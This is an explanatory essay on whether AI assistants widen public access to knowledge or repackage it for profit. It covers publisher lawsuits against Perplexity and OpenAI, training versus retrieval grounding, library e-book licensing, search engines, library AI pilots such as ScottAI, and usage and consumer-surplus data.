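# Does AI widen access to knowledge or repackage it for sale? The debate over knowledge commodification

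## What the dispute is about

Knowledge commodification means turning knowledge that people share or give away into something produced or offered for sale. Scholars were already arguing about it in the 1990s, mostly over patents, copyright and the price of academic journals. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the argument has moved to AI assistants, which are chatbots and agents that run on a large language model and compose answers instead of listing sources as a search engine would. Google's AI Overviews similarly put AI-written summaries on search results pages, usually above the links. A handful of companies own these products, which work from text that other people wrote, much of it free to read. People disagree about whether the products spread that knowledge or sell it back to the public it came from.

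One exchange illustrates most of the dispute. A user typed "How does Merriam Webster define plagiarize" into Perplexity, an AI product that its makers call an answer engine, and got back the dictionary's definition word for word. The example comes from the complaint in a copyright suit that Britannica (2025), the encyclopedia publisher that also owns Merriam-Webster, filed against Perplexity in New York. It is one side's account, and Britannica's lawyers chose the example to embarrass Perplexity.

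The user gained very little information, since anyone can read Merriam-Webster's definitions for free on its website. Perplexity saved the user from visiting the site and going through search results and advertisements, and it let them ask a follow-up question in the same place. This is a minor convenience for one word, but it matters much more when the answer is spread across eight pages.

Perplexity earns almost nothing from supplying a single definition, but the answer gives the user a reason to come back, and the habit of asking there first is worth a lot to the company. It had about 22 million active users in the first half of 2025, some of them paying subscribers, and investors valued it at $20 billion that summer.

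Merriam-Webster gained at most a mention, while its income from subscriptions and advertising depends on people visiting its site. Perplexity says it shows easily clickable sources at the top of each answer and shares revenue with publishers who join its program. The publisher replies that almost no visitors arrive through those links and that Perplexity has never announced what share it pays. The two sides held one call in May 2025 and reached no deal. Perplexity also relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but the courts have not settled how far it extends. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling.

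This example favors the plaintiffs because the user asked for the dictionary's wording by name. People more often just ask what a word means, and the answer may then blend several sources. In another example from the complaint, a question that didn't name Britannica, about nine mysterious disappearances "other than Amelia Earhart", returned the same nine people as Britannica's article, in the same order. But that question almost exactly matches the article's headline, so it is weak evidence of how often such copying happens in ordinary use. How the gains are divided doesn't depend on copying, though, because a good paraphrase also saves the user from clicking through to the source.

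### How an assistant makes an answer

Two different processes can put a sentence from a web page into an assistant's answer, and much confusion about what AI "takes" comes from mixing them up.

Before anyone asks the model a question, a company trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next word. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a compressed and incomplete summary of that text, something like a heavily compressed photograph. People then rate the model's outputs, and the company uses the ratings to adjust the model further. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look at the original text again. Thousands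 of pages about plagiarism may influence a sentence the model writes on the subject, and there is usually no practical way to tell how much each page contributed.

Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation, happens while the user waits. Beforehand, a program called a crawler visits websites and copies their pages into an index. According to the complaint, Perplexity's version then has four steps.

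1. The product receives the user's question.
2. It searches the index and copies out passages that bear on the question.
3. It joins those passages to the question, making one longer prompt.
4. It passes the prompt to a language model, which writes an answer from it.

Perplexity is unusually strict about grounding its answers in retrieved sources. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has said that its answers should contain nothing the product did not retrieve. A grounded answer still needs a trained model to read the passages and write the prose, and that model may come from another firm. Perplexity has used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

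Training and grounding affect a page's author very differently. Training uses a page at the start and leaves no later uses to count. If the author takes the page down the next year, the model keeps whatever it learned from it, so any payment would more or less have to be a fee agreed in advance. Grounding uses the page again with every relevant question. The product records which page it fetched, so the company running it can link to the page, count the uses and in principle pay for each one, though who gets paid is a separate and messier question. Grounding also gives the author some leverage, because the product needs current pages and a site can tell crawlers to stay away. Britannica alleges that Perplexity got around such instructions.

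The earliest chatbots relied on training alone and showed no links. Vincent and Pham (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, an essay on AI and online communities, that crediting sources became possible again only when companies added web search. Even now, a reader who sees only the finished sentence often cannot tell whether it came from training or from a search. Britannica also sued OpenAI, and according to Angelo (2026), in *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement*, the complaint describes ChatGPT answering the same question about "plagiarize" with the same dictionary definition. OpenAI replied that its models train on publicly available data and that fair use covers this.

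### Four kinds of good

Whether anyone can "enclose" a definition depends on what kind of thing a definition is. Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, a property Hess and Ostrom (2003) call subtractability in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*. It is excludable if someone can, without great expense, keep others from using it. Both properties are matters of degree, but combining them gives four rough kinds of goods.

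| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a doughnut, a dictionary on your own shelf | Common-pool good: a fishery, the books in a public library |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a journal subscription, a chatbot subscription | Public good: a fact, a Wikipedia article |

A fact is the clearest example of a public good. Levine's essay on the knowledge commons quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who receives an idea from him gains instruction "without lessening mine". The ideas in a book are not rival either, but the physical copy is, because nobody else can read a library's copy while one borrower has it. Hess and Ostrom classify libraries as common-pool goods partly for this reason and partly because it is hard to turn people away from a library open to everybody.

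A Wikipedia article is as close to a public good as a text can get. A million people can read it at once, and its license lets anyone copy it, so restricting access to the original would achieve little. Wikipedia is also a knowledge commons, a shared resource that a community maintains and anyone may use. Despite the similar name, a common-pool good is a different concept. Hess and Ostrom (2007) stress that a knowledge commons can contain several kinds of good. For example, reading Wikipedia uses nothing up, but its volunteers' time is scarce.

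A chatbot subscription is a club good because the company can shut out anyone who hasn't paid and one subscriber's question barely affects another's, though every answer uses some computing power. Hedoin notes in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era* that AI companies have cut how much use a given fee buys, and that a typical cheap plan costs about $25 a month and a top one roughly $200. Assistants offered for free are club goods too. Vincent and Pham call today's assistants "subsidized club goods". These assistants look like public goods because companies currently charge less than they might, but the companies can reduce or withdraw the subsidy at any time.

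The dispute centers on a hard case, the free web page. Merriam-Webster could put its definitions behind a paywall, but it leaves them open because visitors bring in advertising money. The page is therefore non-rival and fully excludable, but open by choice. Much of what people call public knowledge online is like this, which makes the comparison with the fencing of common land imperfect. When Perplexity repeats a definition, the original remains as freely available as before. Any loss to the public would come later and indirectly, because the page's owner would no longer have a reason to keep it open or up to date.

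### Information and knowledge

"Knowledge" has two meanings in this debate, which the economists Paul David and Dominique Foray separate in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society* (2001). They define knowledge as a person's capacity to act, and information as structured data that remains inert until someone who can interpret it uses it. Knowledge is harder to copy than information. Copying a text costs almost nothing, but learning to do what it describes may take years of practice, partly because skilled people know things they cannot put into words.

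In their examples, a written recipe partly makes up for an absent grandmother, and a user's manual makes it easier for a technician to learn to run a machine. The manual alone is not enough to teach most technicians, though it nearly is for an experienced one with a standard machine. The need for prior skill also makes it harder to classify knowledge as a public good. Scientific papers may be open to all, but only people with the training can use them, which is one reason some economists treat science as closer to a club good. *Conceptualising knowledge governance* cites Kealey and Ricketts, who call it a "contribution good".

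An AI assistant delivers information. It may be better than a manual at helping someone turn that information into knowledge, because it can rephrase a step or answer a question the manual doesn't cover. It may also do the job itself and leave the user no more able to do it than before. Either can happen when answers are cheap, and usage figures don't show which has happened.

Not everyone keeps to the distinction. Hess and Ostrom's 2007 book uses "knowledge" for ideas, information and data alike, as do most people in the AI dispute. This broad use is harmless in discussing who owns a text, but it is misleading in discussing whether anyone has learned something.

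### Three claims that people run together

Critics and defenders of AI assistants tend to argue about three claims as if they were one: that AI makes knowledge easier to reach, that it adds no knowledge, and that it shifts income earned from knowledge to the AI's owners.

The claim that AI widens access is the least contested, at least if "knowledge" means information. Vincent and Pham worry about where this is heading, but still think one can make a strong case that the present arrangement gives more people more use than the previous one did.

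The claim that AI only repackages knowledge fits some uses very well, including the case of "plagiarize", but is false of others. A grounded answer to a question about a definition or a date is almost bound to add nothing new, since its purpose is to restate what the fetched pages contain. Farrell and colleagues go further and class large models with writing, print and internet search, as technologies that let people use what others have already learned. But they also expect these models to help find connections that no single person has noticed, and Hedoin says outright that language models can create new knowledge.

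The income claim is that sources lose money and AI companies gain it, but evidence for the loss is not necessarily evidence for the gain. Tailwind Labs gives away a popular toolkit for styling web pages and sells commercial products alongside it. In a January 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), its chief executive, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the free documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, while the toolkit was growing faster than ever. The documentation was the only way customers found the paid products. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that he laid off three of his four engineers and blamed AI. That is his own explanation, and a business can lose revenue for other reasons. The lost income also did not necessarily go to AI companies, and some of it may have gone to no one.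 AI companies lose money on some of what they offer, and Hedoin notes that nobody has yet established that the business as a whole is profitable.

All three claims can be true at once, and in a case like Tailwind's they plausibly are. A programmer asks an assistant how to center a box on a page and within seconds gets an answer that repeats what the manual already explained. The programmer doesn't visit the manual, and so doesn't see its notice for the paid products.

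Hedoin finds the same combination in academic publishing. Researchers write articles and review each other's work without payment from the journals. Their universities pay their salaries and then buy the results back through subscriptions. Publishers make the articles available to subscribers around the world, contribute little to the findings, and earn operating margins that he puts at 25% to 40%. Science has kept growing all the same. The parallel is imperfect, because a researcher who publishes gets a reputation and perhaps a promotion, while the writer of a dictionary entry gets neither from an AI answer. But it is enough to show that assistants could be valuable without adding anything new, as public libraries are, and that someone could be selling knowledge even though many answers are free.

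The positions in the dispute differ mainly in which claim they start from. Some start from access and see AI as the widest opening of knowledge since the web. Others start from income and control and describe AI as enclosure, a word borrowed from the fencing of common fields. A third group holds that AI passes on what people already know, which can be praise or a complaint depending on the speaker. They disagree about whether AI creates knowledge, whether its users end up better informed, what happens to the sites and communities it draws on, who gets paid, and whether people will keep writing things down for everyone to read.

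## How libraries, search engines and AI assistants supply knowledge

Libraries, search engines and AI assistants are all intermediaries between the people who produce knowledge and the people who use it. Critics of AI assistants usually compare them with the other two, often remembering libraries and search engines as better than they were. The important differences are practical, such as how each intermediary gets its material, what data it collects about its users, and what remains if it is shut down.

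### Libraries

A public library buys most of its printed books and can lend each copy until it wears out. In the United States, the first-sale doctrine, a rule of copyright law, lets it do so without the publisher's permission. National libraries also receive books through legal deposit, which requires publishers to give them a copy of what they publish. The British Library receives every printed book published in the United Kingdom this way, and five other libraries, including the Bodleian in Oxford, can claim a copy too.

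A library borrower gets a whole work, with its author, publisher and date, and can read each sentence in the context of its argument. Publishers decide what to print, and librarians decide what to stock. A borrower who doesn't know what to look for can ask a librarian, whose training is largely in finding out what a person needs before fetching anything.

Libraries record each loan to keep track of who has which book. Many library systems delete the link between borrower and book when the book comes back, and nearly every American state has a law protecting the confidentiality of library records.

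Taxpayers fund public libraries, mostly through local government. Authors earn a royalty on each copy a library buys. About 35 countries add a public lending right, under which the government pays authors for library loans. Britain estimates the loans from a sample of libraries and in most recent years has paid between ten and fifteen pence for each, up to £6,600 per author. The United States has no such scheme, so an American novelist's earnings from a library's copy don't depend on how often it is borrowed.

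### What libraries rent

A library can keep a printed book even if the publisher goes bankrupt or later regrets publishing it. Libraries have no such guarantee for much of what they now offer, because the first-sale doctrine covers physical copies and publishers generally license e-books to libraries instead of selling them.

In 2011 the publisher HarperCollins introduced a library e-book license that expired after 26 loans, or about a year of two-week loans. Other large publishers settled on licenses that expire after two years. An American library may pay around $60 for a popular title that a reader can buy for $15, and when the license expires it must pay again or drop the book. Most of these licenses also allow only one reader at a time, so people wait for a file that a thousand of them could read at once. This limit makes a non-rival good behave like a rival one, in the terms of the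 previous section's table.

Publishers have a reasonable case for treating library e-books differently from printed books. An e-book never wears out, and borrowing one from home is a much closer substitute for buying it than a trip to the library is. Still, libraries have little room to lend digital copies on their own terms. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books that it owned and lent the scans to one reader at a time. Four publishers sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use.

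Journals are a harder case because the public has often paid for the research already. Hedoin describes a system of academic publishing in which universities buy back their own researchers' work, and this system also limits what the public can read. Someone without a university login is commonly asked to pay $30 or more for one article, and few public libraries can afford the subscriptions that would remove the charge. When the University of California let its contract with the publisher Elsevier lapse in 2019, its researchers lost direct access to new articles but kept most of the older ones, because the university had secured permanent rights to them. Governments have begun to change the terms. Since July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to make their accepted manuscripts free to read on publication, though the rule doesn't apply to older papers.

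Real libraries are also less private than the ideal. An American who borrows a library e-book for a Kindle completes the loan on Amazon's website, under Amazon's privacy terms.

### Search engines

A search engine uses a crawler to index web pages without buying them. The index records the words on each page and where they occur. When someone enters a query, the engine finds candidate pages in the index, ranks them and shows each with its title, address and a short extract. Few site owners want to keep the crawler out, because a page that isn't in the index gets hardly any visitors.

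Google ranks pages with a formula designed by its engineers, rather than having people pick the pages for each query. The formula originally relied heavily on how many other pages linked to a page. Advertisers buy places around the results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Public Knowledge* (2025), an essay from Charles Sturt University in Australia, describes search engines as the gatekeepers of a web on which, in theory, anyone can publish. Most searchers never go past the first page of results, so few of them will find a page listed on the fifth, even though it is public.

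Advertisers fund search engines, which record queries, clicks and location partly to choose which advertisements to show. The sites that search engines link to get visits, which they can turn into advertising income, subscriptions or donations. If a search engine closed, the pages would still be on their owners' sites but would be harder to find. Google also offered its own saved copies of pages until 2024.

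Search engines were starting to replace lists of links with answers well before chatbots. From the mid-2010s, Google often placed a short extract from one page above the results and presented it as the answer. In 2021, when people asked which was the ugliest language in India, Google's answer was Kannada, which some 40 million people speak (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Somebody had written that on a web page, and the extract made it look like Google's finding.

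### AI assistants

An assistant gets its material through training and grounding, described in the previous section. It writes new prose, usually with links when it has searched the web. The material is filtered at several stages that the user cannot see. The company chooses the training text and the people who rate the model's outputs. A retrieval system selects which pages to fetch, and the model draws on only some of their content. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, adds another step. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it breaks one question into many related searches and writes a single response from the results.

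People tell assistants far more than they tell search engines. Someone who would type six words about a landlord into a search engine may paste the landlord's letter into an assistant and explain how much money they have left in the bank. Advertising has made this information more valuable. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a report on the launch, explains that the company tailors them to the current conversation, past chats, location and personal details, and that users can turn the tailoring off. According to OpenAI, advertisers don't see conversations and advertisements don't influence answers, though outsiders can't easily check the second claim.

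OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, services for organizations, and fees from developers who build on its models. By the end of August, advertising was earning $1 billion at an annual rate, and OpenAI credits it with helping to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user, so other income must cover most of the cost. By October the advertisements had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

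When an AI assistant uses a web page, it provides at most a link to the page, which may bring a visit. A minority of large publishers also have license agreements with AI companies.

When a provider withdraws its service, users of an AI assistant keep less than users of a library or search engine. OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then brought one of them, GPT-4o, back for paying users within days because so many people complained. Users had no copies of the models themselves. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on suitable hardware. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker decides, but it has no information from after its training unless someone connects it to a search engine.

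| | Public library | Search engine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gets material by** | Buying copies and licensing digital titles; at national libraries, legal deposit | Crawling and indexing web pages | Training on text, then fetching pages when a question comes |
| **Gives the user** | A whole work | A ranked list of links with extracts | A composed answer, often with links |
| **Who selects** | Publishers, then librarians | A ranking formula, and advertisers who buy places | The company, its retrieval system and the model |
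| **Keeps about the user** | Loans, often only until the book comes back | Searches, clicks, location | Whole conversations, location, account details |
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers | Advertisers | Subscribers, business customers, advertisers, investors |
| **The source receives** | A sale or license fee; in some countries, lending right | Visits | A link, some visits, occasionally a license fee |
| **What outlasts a withdrawal** | Printed copies, but not most licensed ones | The pages themselves | Saved chats, and any open-weight model that someone has downloaded |

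### One question, asked three ways

Suppose a tenant in Manchester moves out and the landlord keeps £200 of the deposit for cleaning. In England the landlord must have lodged the deposit with one of three government-approved schemes. Each scheme runs a free dispute service, in which an adjudicator decides from documents and the landlord has to justify the deduction. The tenant usually has three months from the end of the tenancy to start a dispute. A tenant who knows this is in a strong position, but many don't know the schemes exist.

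At the library, the tenant can use the catalogue to find a tenants' handbook. It explains the deposit schemes in context and describes the evidence that tends to win disputes, such as a signed inventory from the day the tenant moved in. The tenant can see who wrote the book and when. The Renters' Rights Act changed the main form of private tenancy in England in May 2026, so older handbooks are out of date on that. The deposit rules are largely unchanged, but a reader couldn't tell that from an older book. A librarian might ask where the property is and suggest a local advice center, but won't give legal advice. The visit takes an afternoon and is possible only when the branch is open.

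Within seconds, a search engine would probably return the government's page, a housing charity, one of the schemes, a landlords' association, a forum thread and an advertisement or two from firms that pursue claims for a fee. The tenant then has to read several pages and reconcile them, but the web addresses show who published each one. A landlords' association and a tenants' charity may describe "fair wear and tear" differently, and the tenant can see the difference and guess the reason for it.

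An assistant could name the schemes and the deadline, ask what the inventory recorded about the kitchen, and draft the letter. The pages on the list don't include a letter about this particular kitchen, and a tenant who finds official prose difficult may not start a dispute without one. If the answer includes links, the tenant can check whether they support it, but can't see which pages the system passed over or whether the three-month deadline came from a scheme's rules or somebody's blog.

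Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, consider the question "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching web pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of results lets the person asking see this range and learn to tell the sources apart, while an AI-written answer may merge them or pick one. In another example, someone in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without realizing that the right number depends on their insurance. A librarian would know to ask about insurance, and a list would at least show the names of different insurers. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to give a plausible number without saying whom it was for.

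The tenant's question has the same problem, since Scotland has its own deposit schemes and each American state has its own deposit law. Assistants in 2026 often ask where the user lives, or already have that information. They handle this better than Shah and Bender expected, but only experiments can show how often people catch the remaining mistakes.

### Before the products: Metzler against Shah and Bender

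Shah and Bender were replying to a proposal by Google researchers Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking Search*, which carried a note that it was not a plan for any Google product. Metzler and colleagues argued that people who need information would like to ask an expert, but a search engine gives them references and leaves them to do the reading. Language models could already write a fluent reply. Metzler and colleagues called these models dilettantes because training taught them which words go together but not which document a statement came from, so they could not support what they wrote.

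They proposed replacing the index with a single model that would learn the links between words and documents as well as those between words and other words. It would find, rank and summarize information and answer questions, returning either prose or the identifiers of relevant documents. Their example was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a page of links, and the language models of 2021 returned a fluent paragraph with no sources. The proposed system would present the evidence on both sides and cite it, much as a good Wikipedia article does. They left large problems open, including how to give billions of documents identifiers that a model can learn and how to update the model when the documents change.

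Shah and Bender, both at the University of Washington, objected to the method and the goal. They objected to the method because they believed language models learn the form of language but not its meaning. They thought such models were not built to do arithmetic or reason about time, and that improving them would not change this. That part of their argument has held up poorly, since current models do arithmetic, write working software and prove mathematical theorems.

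Their objection to the goal applies however good the models are. Following earlier work by the information scientist Gary Marchionini, they distinguished between looking up a fact, learning about a subject and investigating it. "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" is a lookup, and they accepted that a conversational system can serve lookups well. Someone wondering how to prepare for the climb doesn't yet know what to ask, and finds out partly by browsing results. An answer in confident prose gives that person the impression that the search is over. It also hides how widely the sources differ, and if it is wrong, it can be hard to recover from. They called such a system a technologist's dream and saw no evidence that users had asked for it.

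In 2020, the German computer scientist Benno Stein and his colleagues Martin Potthast and Matthias Hagen criticized direct answers, arguing that the honest reply to most questions is "It depends". Stein later told MIT Technology Review that even perfect technology would not fix this, because for many questions nobody knows what a good answer is. But he doubted that many people would use a system that laid out reasons for and against, since most never reach a second page of results. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the company had no plans yet to turn the research into products.

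That was in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google began putting AI Overviews on its American results pages in May 2024. The makers of these products adopted Metzler's goal but not his design. They kept the index and put a language model on top of it, which was a cheaper way to get citations. In May 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*).

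Those figures count anyone who uses a feature once in a month, and most searching still happens elsewhere. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches the analytics firm Similarweb tracked in October, according to Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, though the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Mode is also becoming harder to separate from ordinary search. Google has not made it the default, but a follow-up question on an ordinary results page leads into it, and the search consultant Marie Haynes told PPC Land that during her own test she "didn't have to click on any of these websites". By November, Haynes (2026) described AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary search as becoming one product in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

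Google has its own reasons for caution, since growth in its search revenue slowed for a second straight quarter in the autumn. *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (Southern, 2026) reports that one explanation was that AI Mode earns less. Google did not separately show website owners how many clicks its AI features send them until December 2026, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

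Besides links, Shah and Bender wanted systems to be open about the economic forces that shape results. They pointed out that public bodies have often run information systems as public goods, which made corporate control the exception. Public libraries are the obvious place to look for AI run on those terms.

### AI inside the library

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has had a library AI assistant, ScottAI, since July 2025. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes the assistant, which the librarian Haoyong Lan built to answer questions about the university's libraries and their holdings. In February 2026 a user asked whether the libraries offered audiobook streaming. ScottAI wrongly answered that they did, based on a 2019 news article on the libraries' own website, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it.

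The assistant had faithfully reported an authoritative source, but it couldn't tell that the article's age, seven years, mattered. The old tenants' handbook with no date on its cover posed the same problem. Lan then connected ScottAI to the live catalogue and other databases, so that it no longer depended mainly on web pages. Librarians write instructions on which source suits which question, and they try to make the system fail with questions from their own fields. Some tests have turned up outdated pages on the website, which staff then corrected for everyone.

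ScottAI has also helped a user clarify a request and find a specialist source, which Shah and Bender thought only a human specialist could do well. The user wanted research by Charles M. Eastman on building information modeling, but the first search brought up the newspaper columnist Charles M. Blow. ScottAI identified the mismatch, asked for more detail and eventually sent the user to CumInCAD, an index of research on computer-aided architecture that the user did not need to know about beforehand. This is one favorable conversation that the library chose to publish, and ScottAI logged only 1,414 sessions in its first year, or about four a day.

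It also depends on the large companies, since Lan built it with Google's Vertex AI tools. BiblioCommons, which supplies catalogue software to public libraries, has been testing AI features that run on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud. Libraries that want a conversational service can write the instructions and control the sources, but they mostly rent the model, as they rent e-books.

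Other libraries are moving more slowly. University libraries in Ontario have finished a first phase of testing AI for online reference questions, and OCUL's *Advancing Responsible AI in Libraries Through Collaboration, Learning, and Innovation* (2026) concludes from the consortium's AI pilots that people still need to check the output. The Bodleian Libraries (2026) adopted a policy in September that puts the integrity and provenance of their collections first. The American Library Association's national advice, *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, issued in June, treats refusing or discontinuing an AI system, like using one, as a normal professional decision.

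Public libraries that have written policies tend to be mildly in favor of AI. Information Today's *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (2026) examined documents from 16 public library systems and found that most take a stance of "responsible innovation", though they differ widely in how much risk they will accept. Having a written policy at all is unusual. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park et al., 2026) surveyed 327 public library workers that spring and found that 9% had an AI policy at their library, 53% had none, 21% said one was on the way, and the rest weren't sure. The survey counted workers, not libraries, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Among the 29 respondents who did have a policy, most rated it "not at all useful" for judging AI tools or for teaching the public about them. Fifteen of them listed what their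 policy left out, and they most often named how patrons use AI, which came up twelve times.

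## The case that AI widens access to knowledge

Most of what people need to know was already free to read before ChatGPT. Laws, textbooks, medical research and Wikipedia were all online. The case for AI starts from the claim that this access helped little, because a page is useless to someone who can't find it, read its language, follow its argument or see what it means for their situation. On this view, the main barrier to knowledge was the time and skill it took to get from a text to a decision, especially for people with little of either, and AI assistants reduce how much of both is needed.

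People who hold this view can admit that assistants depend on other people's work. Vincent and Pham worry about that dependence, but they think an account with an AI coding assistant is now more useful to most people than the raw archive of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, even though the archive is much closer to a true public good.

### Four costs of using free knowledge

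Things are easier to find when you know what they're called. A homeowner in England whose neighbor starts digging deep foundations beside the house has rights under a law that anyone can read online, and the neighbor should often have given a month's notice. But the law is called the Party Wall Act, and someone worried about digging has no reason to search for that name. An AI assistant can identify the act from a description of the digging. Search engines have become good at this too, so the advantage is small for simple questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) calls requests for facts, such as a runner asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, a very close substitute for web search.

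Language is a bigger barrier. English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles, while the Burmese edition has little more than 100,000. Translation software has handled Burmese for over a decade, but readers first had to find the English page, usually by searching in English. An AI assistant can take a question in Burmese, search English sources and answer in Burmese. It tends to make more mistakes in languages with little text online, so translation is often worst for the people who would gain most from it.

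The third barrier is understanding. Patients can now read many new medical papers for free, partly because of the American rule on publicly funded research. A patient may learn from one that a drug had a "hazard ratio" of 0.75 for heart attacks, meaning that, at any given time, people taking the drug were having heart attacks at three quarters of the rate of people not taking it. The patient probably wants to know how many heart attacks the drug prevents, which depends on how common they were to begin with. The same ratio can mean a drop from 4 in 100 people to 3, or from 40 in 100 to about 32. An AI assistant can explain this, do the arithmetic, and use simpler words if the patient is still confused.

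Applying knowledge used to require another person's help more often than the other steps did. The marathon's qualifying times are the same for everyone, but the runner in Chatterji and colleagues' example might also ask for a training plan that fits their goals and current fitness. General training advice has always been easy to get, and a coach's job is to fit it to one runner. The letter about the Manchester tenant's kitchen is a similar case. Defenders of AI see the largest gain here, even if the user learns nothing, because the alternative was to pay a professional or know one.

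### Who uses AI, and for what

Much of the best evidence on what people do with assistants comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in the findings. Six of the seven people who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* worked there. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025 and used a language model to sort the messages by topic, so that nobody had to read them. They checked the sorting against human judgments on a public set of chatbot conversations. The sample excludes business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

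By July 2025, 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, about a tenth of the world's adults. The mix of topics people used it for had changed quickly over the previous year.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share of messages, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing (including editing and translation) | 36% | 24% |
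| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help (including programming) | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

These topics correspond loosely to the four costs. Requests for information mostly involve finding it, and translation is the third most common kind of request under writing. Tutoring or teaching accounts for about 10% of all messages, and much of the remaining practical guidance applies general knowledge to one person's case. Since total messages grew almost sixfold in the same year, the number seeking information must have grown about tenfold.

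Part of that growth comes from people switching from one intermediary to another. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of Google hasn't gained access to anything new. Tutoring and tailored advice are better evidence for the access case because search engines never offered them, but the usage figures can't show which users would otherwise have asked a teacher or a friend.

In OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information seeking still lead, while images and other media have risen to 7.8% of messages. By November 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT's search-like questions equalled about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that the company counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data show a different result. Free Press Journal's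 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes.

If AI widens access to knowledge, its users should include people who were poorly served before, and some evidence suggests that they do. The share of ChatGPT users with typically masculine first names fell from about 80% among early users to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

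Those are relative growth rates, which tend to be high in places that started near zero. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of the year, with 27.5% in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and found that the gap was widening. Both reports can be right. If one country goes from 1% of adults to 10% and another from 10% to 30%, the first has grown much faster, but the gap between them has widened from 9 points to 20.

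Microsoft's figures are also rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft scales up anonymized usage data from its own platforms to each country's population, and that the results are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They are probably also less certain where most people go online by phone.

AI can't widen access to knowledge for the nearly four billion people who, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, lack the basics it depends on, such as electricity, an internet connection and a device. Language is a separate barrier. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. The 2026 report attributes part of the faster growth in AI use in Asia to models that had become better at Asian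 languages. This suggests AI can lower the language barrier, though South Korea and Japan, two of the countries with the largest gains, were already rich and well connected.

### What users would want for giving it up

Most people pay nothing for AI, so its price is a poor measure of what it's worth to them. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a user and what the user pays for it. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of at least $97 billion in 2024.

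The estimate comes from choice experiments. Researchers offer people money to give up a service for a month. They vary the sum from person to person, and the share who accept each sum shows how much people value the service. In careful versions, the researchers carry out some of the choices, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Collis and Brynjolfsson put the average value at about $98 a month. Multiplying that by some 82 million American users and twelve months gives roughly $97 billion a year.

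A serious problem with the method is that people generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. In 2017, Brynjolfsson, Collis and another colleague found that the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, a sum hardly anyone would pay for them. A minority who name very large sums can also skew the average.

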